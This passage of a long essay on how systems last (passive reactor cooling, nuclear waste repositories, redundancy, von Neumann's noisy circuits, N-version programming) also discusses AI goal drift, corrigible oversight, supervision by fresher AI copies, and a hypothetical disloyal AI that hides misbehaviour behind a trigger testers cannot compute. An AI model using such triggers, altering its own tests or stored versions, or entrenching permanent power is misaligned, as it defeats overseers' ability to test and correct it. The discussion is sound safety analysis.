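| A | Nothing | Nothing has to | A containment wall |
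| B | Fluid only | The heat itself | A loop in which warm water rises and cool water sinks |
| C | Fluid and mechanical parts | A change in the process | A pressurised tank that empties into the reactor when the reactor's pressure falls |
| D | Fluid and mechanical parts | A signal or stored energy | A raised water tank with a valve that a battery opens |

The last three grades have a weakness in common, which is that the natural forces behind them are often small. Suppose that a loop of pipe is 10 metres tall, with water at 60°C on one side and 40°C on the other. The cooler water is denser by about 9 kilograms per cubic metre, and the pressure that drives the flow is the difference in density times gravity times height:

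9 × 9.8 × 10 ≈ 880 pascals

That is the pressure under nine centimetres of water. A household pump can push a few hundred times harder. A pump will usually overcome some dirt or a slightly narrow pipe, but either one could slow the flow too much in a passive loop. IRSN calls this a functional failure, because the system stops doing its job even though no part has broken. If the same effect drives several systems, they can all fail together.

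Passive systems are also hard to test. Engineers can start an emergency pump every month to see whether it runs, but they can't easily fill a working reactor's containment with steam to see whether enough of it condenses. They rely on small models and computer simulations instead, and have to show that the results hold at full size and at the temperatures of an accident. IRSN adds that there is little experience of how passive systems perform in real accidents.

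Many designs also need a valve to open before gravity can work. If the only valve fails once in a thousand attempts, the whole system fails at least that often. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. Unit 1 had a passive cooler called an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor turned back to water inside a tank and ran down again under gravity. None of the operators on shift had used it before that day. Shortly before the tsunami arrived, they had closed a valve in it so that the reactor would not cool too fast. The flood then knocked out the batteries, so they could no longer tell which valves were open. The loss of power also triggered the same signal as a broken pipe, which closed more valves. The fuel began to melt within hours.

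The IAEA's warning that passive does not mean reliable is therefore well founded, but passive designs do seem to be safer than the plants they would replace. In its passive AP1000 reactor, the American company Westinghouse cut the number of safety valves by about half and the length of safety piping by about four fifths. It calculated a chance of serious core damage of about 5 in 10 million per year, a hundredth of the roughly 5 in 100,000 for older plants that rely on pumps. Passivity may not account for most of this improvement. The French company Areva calculated a risk of less than one in a million per year for its EPR, a design of similar age that uses four separate sets of active safety equipment. All these figures are estimates, and those for passive designs depend on the failure probabilities that IRSN considers hard to establish.

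In an emergency, the AP1000 can also go only 72 hours before people have to refill its water tank. That gives them a chance to bring in pumps and fuel, but it is a very short time for a machine that has to last for centuries.

### Waste that only has to stay put

A repository for nuclear waste is the strongest case for passive design. Onkalo, on Finland's west coast, is a set of tunnels more than 400 metres down in rock almost two billion years old. Its owner, Posiva, plans to seal used fuel inside iron frames, put each frame in a copper canister with walls about five centimetres thick, and lower the canister into a hole lined with clay. The clay swells when wet, closing gaps and slowing the movement of water. Once Posiva has filled the tunnels, nothing will have to move, switch on or receive a signal, and nobody will have to remember the site.

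The repository's barriers are the opposite of a series system, because waste reaches the surface only if it gets through the canister, the clay and the rock. The barriers are also made of different materials, so one kind of damage is less likely to ruin them all than if they were three layers of copper. They are not fully independent, since an earthquake could break a canister and open a path through the rock at the same time.

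Scientists still argue about the copper. In 2007 researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that copper corrodes slowly even in water without oxygen, contrary to what earlier safety studies had assumed. Other groups had trouble reproducing the result. Sweden plans to use the same kind of canister, and in 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve the country's repository until the builders supplied better evidence. The government approved it in 2022. The canister is a very simple object, but the dispute over it took fifteen years because it has to last for something like 100,000 years.

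Other sites have failed without any part wearing out, because people chose the wrong place or put the wrong thing in it. From 1967 West Germany put about 126,000 drums of waste in Asse II, an old salt mine. The rock did not behave as people had expected. Water has been leaking into the mine since the late 1980s, and Germany now plans to remove the drums. At a repository in New Mexico in 2014, a drum burst and released radioactive material because workers elsewhere had packed it with an organic cat litter, which reacted with the waste. The repository took no more waste for almost three years. That mistake came from the human work of filling a repository, which has to happen before the repository can become passive.

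Onkalo has not yet had to work on its own. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. Finland's government first asked its nuclear safety authority for an opinion by the end of 2023, then moved the deadline to the end of 2025. In August 2024 Posiva began a trial run using canisters without real waste. It expects to spend about a hundred years filling the tunnels, and people can start to see how well Onkalo works on its own only after that.

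Hillis thinks that sealing waste away for good may be a mistake. In an interview, Axel and Hillis discuss how planning the clock changed Hillis's view. He now expects people to find uses for the material over the coming millennia, and wants it kept safe but within reach. French law similarly requires the country's planned repository to stay reversible for at least a century, but somebody has to maintain the tunnels for as long as they stay open. A store that needs no maintenance is harder for later generations to change if they disagree with the people who filled it.

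### Fewer jobs, less machinery

The fewer different things an object has to do, the more passive it can be. A sealed repository only has to keep its contents where they are. A passive cooling system also has one job, but it has to start at the right moment, and most of its problems come from the valve that starts it. The clock keeps time by itself but needs visitors' help to do much more. Voyager has to point its antenna, carry out new commands, stay warm, take measurements and transmit them, so it needs computers, thrusters and a staff on Earth.

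A natural effect always does the same thing. Gravity pulls water downhill whether or not anyone wants it there. An object that has to behave differently on different occasions needs a way to detect the occasion and a way to switch, and both can fail.

The Pont du Gard, a Roman bridge in southern France, shows the difference within a single structure. It carried a channel that brought water about 50 kilometres to Nîmes, with a total drop of only some 13 metres. The water flowed without a pump, but it slowly left lime in the channel, which workers had to clear. The water stopped flowing many centuries ago, after maintenance ended. The bridge still stands because it needs only its stones and gravity to stay up.

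This pattern concerns how passive a thing can be, and passive things do not always last longer. Voyager has far outlived many simple household objects, partly by giving up jobs. It now runs two or three instruments, down from ten. People would want a superintelligence to do far more kinds of work than NASA ever asked of Voyager, and giving up most of them would defeat the machine's purpose. Some jobs within such a system might still be done passively. For example, a switch that cuts the power whenever a person lets go of it needs little more than a spring.

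### The machines that did not last

All lessons from old machines suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. If 1,000 equally well-made machines each had a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, about six would still work after a century, through luck alone. Anyone who examined those six would probably find something they had in common and might mistake it for the reason they lasted.

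A light bulb in a fire station in Livermore, California, has burned almost continuously since 1901. It has a thick carbon filament, glows very dimly, and rarely goes through the shock of being switched on. All three plausibly help a bulb last, but nobody tracked the other bulbs from the same factory, so nobody knows how many had the same advantages and burned out anyway.

The bias can make simplicity look better than it is. Stone monuments have survived in much larger numbers than bronze statues, mainly because people melted the bronze down. The Long Now Foundation's advice for surviving a very long time is to be "large and worthless", like Stonehenge, or to get lost, which has little to do with the number of moving parts. Old machines may also be less original than they look. The clock in Salisbury Cathedral, which probably dates from 1386, is often called the oldest working clock in the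 world, but it stood unused for decades after 1884. Restorers in the 1950s had to rebuild the part that controls its speed, because an earlier generation had replaced the original with a pendulum.

Hillis's clock and Onkalo avoid survivorship bias because people chose to study them before anyone knew how they would turn out, but they have almost no results yet. Voyager is famous because of its results, so a fairer test is to count every probe in its class. NASA has sent five working spacecraft on paths out of the solar system: Pioneer 10, Pioneer 11, the two Voyagers and New Horizons. NASA planned a 21-month mission for Pioneer 10 and last heard from it after almost 31 years. Pioneer 11 lasted 22 years, and New Horizons, launched in 2006, still works. None of the five failed early, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Voyager.

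However, five is a small number, and the same agency, NASA, built them all with unusual care and money. NASA also lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in August 1993, only eleven months into its flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators never found the cause for certain, but they thought the most likely one was that propellant had seeped past some check valves during the flight and reacted inside the pipes. A check valve is about as simple as a mechanical part can be, and it is passive by the IAEA's definition.

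## Can a complex system outlast a simple one by repairing itself?

The main shrine at Ise in Japan is made of bare wood, and its posts stand directly in the ground, where they rot. Stone would have lasted longer without attention, but people have kept the shrine in existence since the late seventh century by rebuilding it about every 20 years, apart from a gap of more than a century during civil wars. Carpenters build each new shrine on an empty plot beside the old one, so they can look at the old building while they copy it.

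The alternative to having few parts is to have many, check them constantly, and replace the ones that fail. Suppose a pump fails on average once in 10 years, at a constant rate. If a second pump runs beside it and either one is enough, the average time until both have failed is only 15 years. But suppose someone notices each failure and replaces the pump within about a week. One of the two will fail about every 5 years, and the other has about a 1 in 520 chance of failing during the week of the repair. Both will therefore be out of action at the same time only about once every 2,600 years (5 × 520).

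With repair like this, a complex machine can outlast a simple one. If a machine needs 100 different parts, and each has a duplicate and takes a week to repair, the machine would stop about once every 26 years. A machine with a single part of the same quality would last 10 years on average if nobody repaired it. Voyager's duplicated parts helped much less because nobody could replace the ones that failed. The benefit also depends on how quickly parts are repaired. If each repair took a year, the pair of pumps would last about 65 years instead of 2,600.

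### Votes among copies

It is usually obvious when a pump has stopped. A computer that gives a wrong answer may look exactly like one that gives a right answer, so engineers often run three copies and take the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

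In the worst case, where all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, three copies cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and more copies cut it further.

| Copies | Vote is wrong, if each copy errs 10% of the time | Vote is wrong, if each copy errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 80 million |

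Majority voting makes errors more likely when each copy is wrong more than half the time. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Voting can also shorten a machine's life if nobody repairs it. A group of three computers can outvote an error only while at least two of them still work. If each computer lasts 10 years on average, the group lasts 8.3 years on average.

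### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

The part that counts the votes can also fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part, including the vote-counters, sometimes produced errors.

A complex system cannot outlast a simple one without correcting its errors. In one example, a memory holds a single yes or no by passing it round a loop. If each pass has a 1 per cent chance of flipping the answer, then after 100 passes the memory is right only 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. In later work on the same problem, Gács (1986) wrote that stored information decays and a machine has to maintain it actively.

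Now suppose that a vote-counter makes a mistake with probability ε, and that each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η. The chance that its output is wrong is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1 per cent and inputs that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, one vote brings the error down to 3.7 per cent. A second round of voting brings it to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds settle at about 1.03 per cent. The error never drops below 1 per cent, because the last vote-counter can always fail. If ε is more than one in six, further rounds push the error towards 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss.

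Von Neumann's first design for a whole machine needed parts that failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Each further step in a chain of operations also roughly tripled the number of parts, so a chain of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. Von Neumann noted that this was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His better design replaced every wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and no if at most 7 per cent are. Each operation puts a few more wires in the wrong state, so another set of parts mixes the wires and compares them in small groups, which pushes each bundle back towards all on or all off. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a bad result about 3 per cent of the time. A bundle of 10,000 gives one only two or three times in ten billion.

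Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, which would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Such bundles were not feasible in 1952, but making them only 25 per cent larger would have made the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

Because of this steep improvement, each step of a long computation needs not many more copies than each step of a short one. If a computation has w steps, each step can carry only about 1/w of the total risk. Every few extra copies divide the risk by the same factor, so the number of copies of each step only has to grow with the logarithm of w. The protected computation therefore takes about w log w operations instead of w. The logarithm of a trillion is twice the logarithm of a million, so a computation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many copies of each step as one with a million.

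According to Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, von Neumann argued for this result, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made it rigorous. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that in a certain sense almost all functions can be protected with fewer extra parts, using only a fixed multiple of the original number. Some functions do need the logarithmic factor, including parity, which determines whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved this in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, after finding that the earlier proof was not entirely correct. Later work also showed that parts can fail much more often than von Neumann's first design allowed. Tan and colleagues list a result that raises the limit from 0.73 per cent to one in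 six, for circuits in which each part feeds only one other.

So a machine can grow without becoming less reliable, although the series law seemed to imply otherwise. But von Neumann assumed that every part has the same constant chance of error, regardless of what happened before or what the other parts are doing. He called this "an unrealistic assumption", and most of the problems with repair arise when it doesn't hold.

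### Codes that cost less than copies

Stored data needs much less protection than a computation. For example, you can write 16 binary digits in a four-by-four square, then add a check digit at the end of each row and the bottom of each column. Each check digit is chosen to make the number of ones in its row or column even. If one of the 16 digits later flips, its row and column will both have an odd number of ones. The damaged digit is where they cross, so you can flip it back.

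This is a simple error-correcting code. It uses 8 extra digits, whereas keeping three copies of everything would use 32. Repair has to be regular, because two flipped digits in the same row leave that row with an even number of ones, and the checks no longer locate the damage. A computer must therefore read and correct its memory often enough that two errors rarely build up in one block.

Better codes spread their checks over much longer messages. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that if each digit has a fixed chance of flipping, a fixed proportion of extra digits can protect a long enough message almost perfectly. For a 1 per cent chance of flipping, that proportion is about 9 per cent.

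### A plan to keep goals for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies these ideas to whole institutions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

1. People store the institution's goals in one or more AI minds as well as in writing. Later generations can then ask how the goals apply to a case that the founders never imagined.
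2. Error correction protects the stored minds, and the computations they carry out, from small random faults.
3. Copies in many places protect them from fires and earthquakes. When one site is lost, the others replace it, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.
4. AI systems that share the goals do all the work the institution depends on, so it never has to rely on human successors who want something else.
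5. The institution is so much stronger than everyone else, economically and militarily, that nobody can overthrow it.

The essay cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or ending civilisation for good. At that rate, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution could have better odds, because large asteroids and eruptions would kill people mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, while computers could run on nuclear power.

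The argument makes the large assumptions that people already know how to give an AI the goals they intend, that the institution already dominates the world and so can use slow and expensive AI without losing to a rival, and that the AI is about as capable as a human. According to the paper, superintelligence doesn't matter much to the argument. But it matters for a superintelligent servant, because the paper's methods for checking an AI mostly rely on checkers as capable as the system they check.

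Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the steps about storing information and resisting attack are solid. They are less sure that an AI's goals would stay the same, and admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that the institution they describe could last millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology completely if necessary. That is a reasonable argument about survival, but a superintelligence that had to stop learning to last would be of little use to people.

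### Drift without any errors

Error correction makes sure that a computer stores data and runs its programs correctly. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, it does not prevent changes that come from the "correct processing of data". An AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and adjust its habits, and if its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, learning may change its goals too.

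Suppose people ask an AI to keep elections fair. Over fifty years it studies thousands of campaigns and learns, correctly, that many voters believe false things. It gradually comes to think that an election is fair only if the AI has first corrected those beliefs. Its memory is uncorrupted and every program ran as written, so an error-correcting code would detect no errors and would preserve the new goal just as it had preserved the old one.

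The simplest remedy is to reset the AI often to a version that people have tested thoroughly. This gives it little time to drift, and testers have to consider only short stretches of experience. But the AI also forgets whatever it learned since the last reset. That may be fine for an AI that translates documents, but one that has managed a patient's illness for ten years would lose what makes it useful. It could keep written notes, but the notes could carry the drift past a reset. The essay concedes that constantly resetting every system would make competent action impossible.

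One proposal for work that needs long experience is to have less experienced copies of an AI supervise it. A research AI might think about a problem for months while fresher copies approve each new idea before it is used. The fresh copies may not understand an idea that took months to reach, so they have to reject good ideas, accept some that they can't judge, or study them for so long that they risk drifting too. Such supervisors are expected to prevent catastrophes rather than to judge every action correctly.

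Retraining can work in a similar way. When the AI needs a new skill, engineers would look for the smallest change to a trusted version that adds it, then test the result before using it. This slows all learning, and some situations are very hard to stage in a test. For example, a disloyal AI could decide to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors easily, but no tester could calculate them. The essay expresses the hope that tools for reading an AI's internal workings would catch such plans, and gives better-than-even odds that an institution willing to pay for good enough tools could get them.

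Voting among copies of an AI helps against random drift. If odd experiences have changed a few of a hundred copies, the others outvote them, though running them all takes a hundred times the computation. Voting doesn't help if all the copies learn the same lesson from the same world. The most extreme remedy is to keep the AI away from any idea that seems to change its goals, even if that means ending research in philosophy. An AI protected this way would probably stay loyal, but it might be unable to tell its overseers the strongest argument against their plans.

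All these measures block good changes along with bad ones. The paper suggests that an institution might be made to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes, which is close to what a corrigible servant would need.

Formation Research, a group that studies how bad regimes could become permanent, worries that digital error correction would work so well that an AI system could hold power forever. To prevent this, it suggests that builders could give AI systems regular restarts, a limited lifespan, or deliberate random errors in their weights. The group admits that regular restarts would fail if the AI could change its own design, and says its proposals are for AI of roughly human level, not superintelligence.

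### When the copies share a mistake

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy shares. Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the main one because both ran the same program, and more backups running that program would have failed too. An obvious remedy is for separate teams to write separate programs. In the 1980s many engineers assumed that such programs would fail independently, and some railways and aircraft already used pairs of them.

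Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. They then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its answers with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

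Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two occasions, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the mistakes that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some students remembered that the angle at one point could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. The students seem to have made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem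 were harder than others.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one fairly short program. They concluded that systems built from separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that separate versions are useless. The method's supporters attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misstated what the two had done.

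Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 different models and asked each for a version in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

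Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single programs' total, and removing it would have cut their average to about 173. Voting worked very well against a program whose failures were its own, and much less well against mistakes that many programs shared. The worst group of three still failed 419 times.

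Even a small overlap in errors makes voting much less reliable, just as the two pumps were less reliable because one flood could disable both. If the nine copies in the table share a tenth of their errors, their vote fails about once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 80 million. Builders also can't easily show that the overlap is small enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Copies of one AI model have the same weights and training, so their errors are likely to overlap much more than those of the students' programs did.

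### Which version is the right one?

To repair something, you have to know what it should be like. The carpenters at Ise can refer to the old shrine next door. Knight and Leveson used their gold program as a reference, and Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program and checked it with 82 tests. In an error-correcting code, the check digits in the message serve as the reference.

Repairs are much harder to verify in an AI that changes itself. If the two-hundredth version of a medical AI refuses a treatment that the first version recommended, it may have learned that the treatment is harmful, or its aims may have drifted. Comparing the two versions doesn't show which one is right.

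If engineers always go back to the original version, the AI will become outdated, like the clock that kept perfect solar time after the railways brought in standard time. If they compare each version only with the one before, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose each weekly update changes one decision in 1,000, too few to worry a reviewer, and the changes never cancel out. After 20 years, the AI would decide about 65 per cent of cases differently from the original, despite passing every weekly check.

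Von Neumann noticed a small version of this problem in circuits that feed their output back into their input. If such a circuit makes a single mistake, the mistake becomes its new memory and stays there. He described this kind of machine as one that "remembers its mistakes". Researchers have begun to measure how much AI agents deteriorate as they accumulate memories, but a system that rewrites its own code could also change the tests meant to catch the damage.

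A corrigible AI can avoid this problem, because its overseers can decide which version it should be repaired to match. They can keep the original version, the latest one and some in between, look at where they disagree, and choose. This works only while people can understand the disagreements and the AI can't alter the stored versions or the process for choosing between them. Those parts should probably be simple and fixed, more like Hillis's clock than a self-repairing machine, even if the rest of the AI is complex and changes over time.

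### What a cell loses when it loses its spare parts

Living things are the best evidence that complexity can help a system last, and biologists have tested this by removing genes. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, Hutchison and colleagues (2016) started with a synthetic copy of a bacterium that infects goats, which had 901 genes. They removed every gene they could without killing the cell or making it grow too slowly to work with. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, and they did not know exactly what 149 of them do.

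The researchers' first designs failed partly because some pairs of genes did the same essential job. The cell survived if either gene was missing, so each looked unnecessary when the researchers tested it separately, but removing both killed the cell.

JCVI-syn3.0 grows in a warm, rich broth that supplies almost all the nutrients it needs, with no competitors and no immune system to attack it. Even in these sheltered conditions, it takes about three hours to double in number, compared with about one hour for the 901-gene cell, and its cells have odd shapes and sizes. A later version with 19 genes put back grows faster and looks much more normal. Ordinary *E. coli*, which has to survive in guts and rivers and withstand starvation, has more than 4,000 genes. In comfortable laboratory conditions, researchers can delete about nine in ten of those genes, one at a time, and the cell still grows.

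*Evolution of a Minimal Cell* (Moger-Reischer et al., 2023) measured how removing genes affected a cell's fitness, meaning how well it grows in competition with others. Cutting the genome from 901 genes to 493 had reduced fitness by more than half. The researchers then let both types of cell evolve for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations. The minimal cell regained all the fitness it had lost, and its relative fitness rose 39 per cent faster than that of the 901-gene cell.

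The recovery is encouraging for simple systems because it shows that a stripped-down cell is not doomed. But the cell recovered through random mutations, which spread because they made it multiply faster in that broth, without anyone choosing them. For an AI, that sort of recovery would be value drift, with the system becoming better at surviving and less like what its makers intended. The cell also stayed in sheltered conditions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have coped with cold, hunger or a virus.

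In *Complexity and Robustness* (2002), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argue that most complexity in living things and advanced machines exists to cope with such disturbances. They say a much simpler cell or aircraft could do the same basic job under ideal conditions. The extra parts are mostly sensors, controls and backups for when conditions are bad. These parts protect the system against the shocks it was designed or evolved to handle, but they also make it fragile to other shocks in new ways.

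They explain this with a model of a forest. A landowner plants trees on a large grid, and now and then a spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. If the owner plants at random, the trees join up into one huge patch once they cover about 59 per cent of the squares, and a single spark can then burn most of the forest. A cleverer owner leaves narrow firebreaks, many where sparks are common and few where they are rare. This forest can hold far more trees and still lose very few in a typical fire. But if the weather changes and sparks start landing where they used to be rare, they will hit the largest unbroken patches, and the losses will be enormous.

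Resets, votes and supervisors are like firebreaks, in that designers will put most of them where they expect an AI to go wrong. Over several centuries, the AI will almost certainly meet something they didn't expect. The protective parts can also cause a disaster themselves. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its computer security software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the machines could no longer start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

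## How much complexity does a useful superintelligence need?

The code that trains an AI model can be very short, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that a useful superintelligence cannot be simple. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) presents a 200-line program that builds and trains a small language model without any outside software libraries. The model learns from 32,000 names to make up new ones. Before training, it predicts the next character no better than a random pick from 27 options, the 26 letters and a marker for the end of a name. After about a minute of training on a laptop, its uncertainty has dropped to that of a random pick from about 11. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, describes the file in a comment at the top of the code as "the complete algorithm" and everything else as "just efficiency".

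Karpathy's model has 4,192 weights. Commercial models use much the same method but have hundreds of billions of weights and learn from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), according to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026).

Most of the extra complexity comes from the data. Anyone who has the training code, the data and a record of the random choices can run the training again and get the same weights. This sets an upper limit on the description length of the weights, the length of the shortest program that produces them:

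K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random choices) + c

Here K stands for description length, and c is a small constant for the instructions that join everything. The random choices include the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Karpathy's program derives them all from one fixed number, 42, so they add almost nothing to the description length. A large training run is harder to repeat exactly because thousands of chips work in parallel, and small differences in timing can change how they round their sums. A complete record would have to include those differences too.

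Training code contains a method of learning, but the knowledge comes from text that people wrote. Similarly, the instruction "copy out the telephone directory" is five words long, but nobody can follow it without the directory.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the model's description length. The file of weights gives another, because copying the file reproduces the model. At one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, take up 671 gigabytes, while ten trillion tokens of text would fill about 40,000 gigabytes. The true description length may be lower, since engineers can often compress a trained model or delete many of its weights with little loss, but nobody has shrunk such a model to anywhere near the size of the code.

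A model can have a fairly short description if it needs no outside data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which fit on a page. Its network had tens of millions of weights, but anyone with the code, the rules and the random choices made in training could reproduce them. An AI can't work out the side effects of every drug or the land law of Kenya from a page of rules, so it has to learn them from data.

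Even a very long description fits in one file, and a file that nobody changes counts as one moving part. So the length of the description does not determine how many moving parts a superintelligence needs.

### Why no short program can learn everything

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict any endless sequence of ones and zeros that some program can generate. The predictor reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited data, memory and computing time.

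Even so, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n must itself have a description length of about n or more. If p is the predictor,

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that stays the same however large n is.

The proof starts from the fact that for every predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a very simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

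| Digits so far | Predictor's guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although a child could continue the sequence 1010. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same method would produce a different sequence that defeats that one too.

The opposite sequence cannot be much more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each output. That program consists of the predictor's code plus a few extra lines of length c. Suppose the predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n. It never learns the opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a description length greater than n. The program must therefore be longer than n, and the predictor's code longer than n − c, which proves the theorem.

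Random guessing does not help the predictor, because the program that builds the sequence can calculate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. The predictor therefore does hardly better than a coin toss.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n is enough. It runs every program of length up to n in parallel, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts whatever that program produces next. Some of the programs get stuck and never produce another digit, and no general method can identify them all, so Legg's predictor stores the number of programs that never get stuck. At each step it waits until that many have produced enough digits, then ignores the rest. Storing the number takes about n bits, plus a little extra to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant, so the theorem's lower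 limit is almost as high as it could be.

Above a certain n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits, even when it can. Legg put this threshold at around 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of ordinary text.

Suppose that such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and output the predictor that the proof was about. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus about 30 bits to store the number one million, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But by the theorem, that predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Running every program at once does not avoid the problem, because above the limit nobody can prove which number the predictor should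 store.

Legg concluded that work on very general prediction would have to become mainly experimental. This is a problem for a machine meant to last for centuries, because experiments cannot cover that much time. Engineers could still prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes to a certain file.

### Why one world may be easier than all of them

Legg's theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, including the ones that defeat other predictors. The world is a single environment, and most of it existed before anyone built an AI. Criminals and hostile governments would try to create situations that defeat a superintelligence, but diseases and the weather aren't designed to do so.

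A predictor for one sequence never needs to be much longer than the sequence's description, and it can be far shorter. For example, a million random binary digits repeated forever take about a million bits to describe, but a simple predictor can learn the sequence by looking for the repeat and copying it. The same predictor can learn any other repeating sequence. To keep predicting this one, though, it has to remember the million digits. Short training code similarly combines a simple method with a very large memory that fills up from the data.

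Legg also showed that the only sequences that need a long predictor are almost impossible to compute. If some program can produce the nth digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, one particular short predictor can learn that sequence. It tries every program of length up to n for a limited time and uses the first that fits. Almost anything people want to predict probably falls within the 2ⁿ limit. But after only 100 digits, this predictor could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so it is impractical. A real AI has to store much of its knowledge in advance because it doesn't have time to work everything out from scratch.

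Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* applies a similar caution to theorems about computing time. Those theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and real problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through many cities is famously hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A superintelligence could likewise be very useful with good approximations about the one world it works in. Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it doesn't settle how long a useful program has to be.

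### A response for every disturbance

A servant has to deal with whatever happens, and a law from the 1950s sets a minimum on the variety of responses it needs to do so. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied how animals and machines keep themselves stable, called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller has to keep a room at 20°C and can turn on a heater, turn on a cooler, or do nothing. The table gives the resulting temperature.

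| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

With all three responses, the controller can keep the room at 20°C in any weather. Without the cooler, the closest it can get on a hot day is 30°C. If it has only one response, the room will be a different temperature in each kind of weather.

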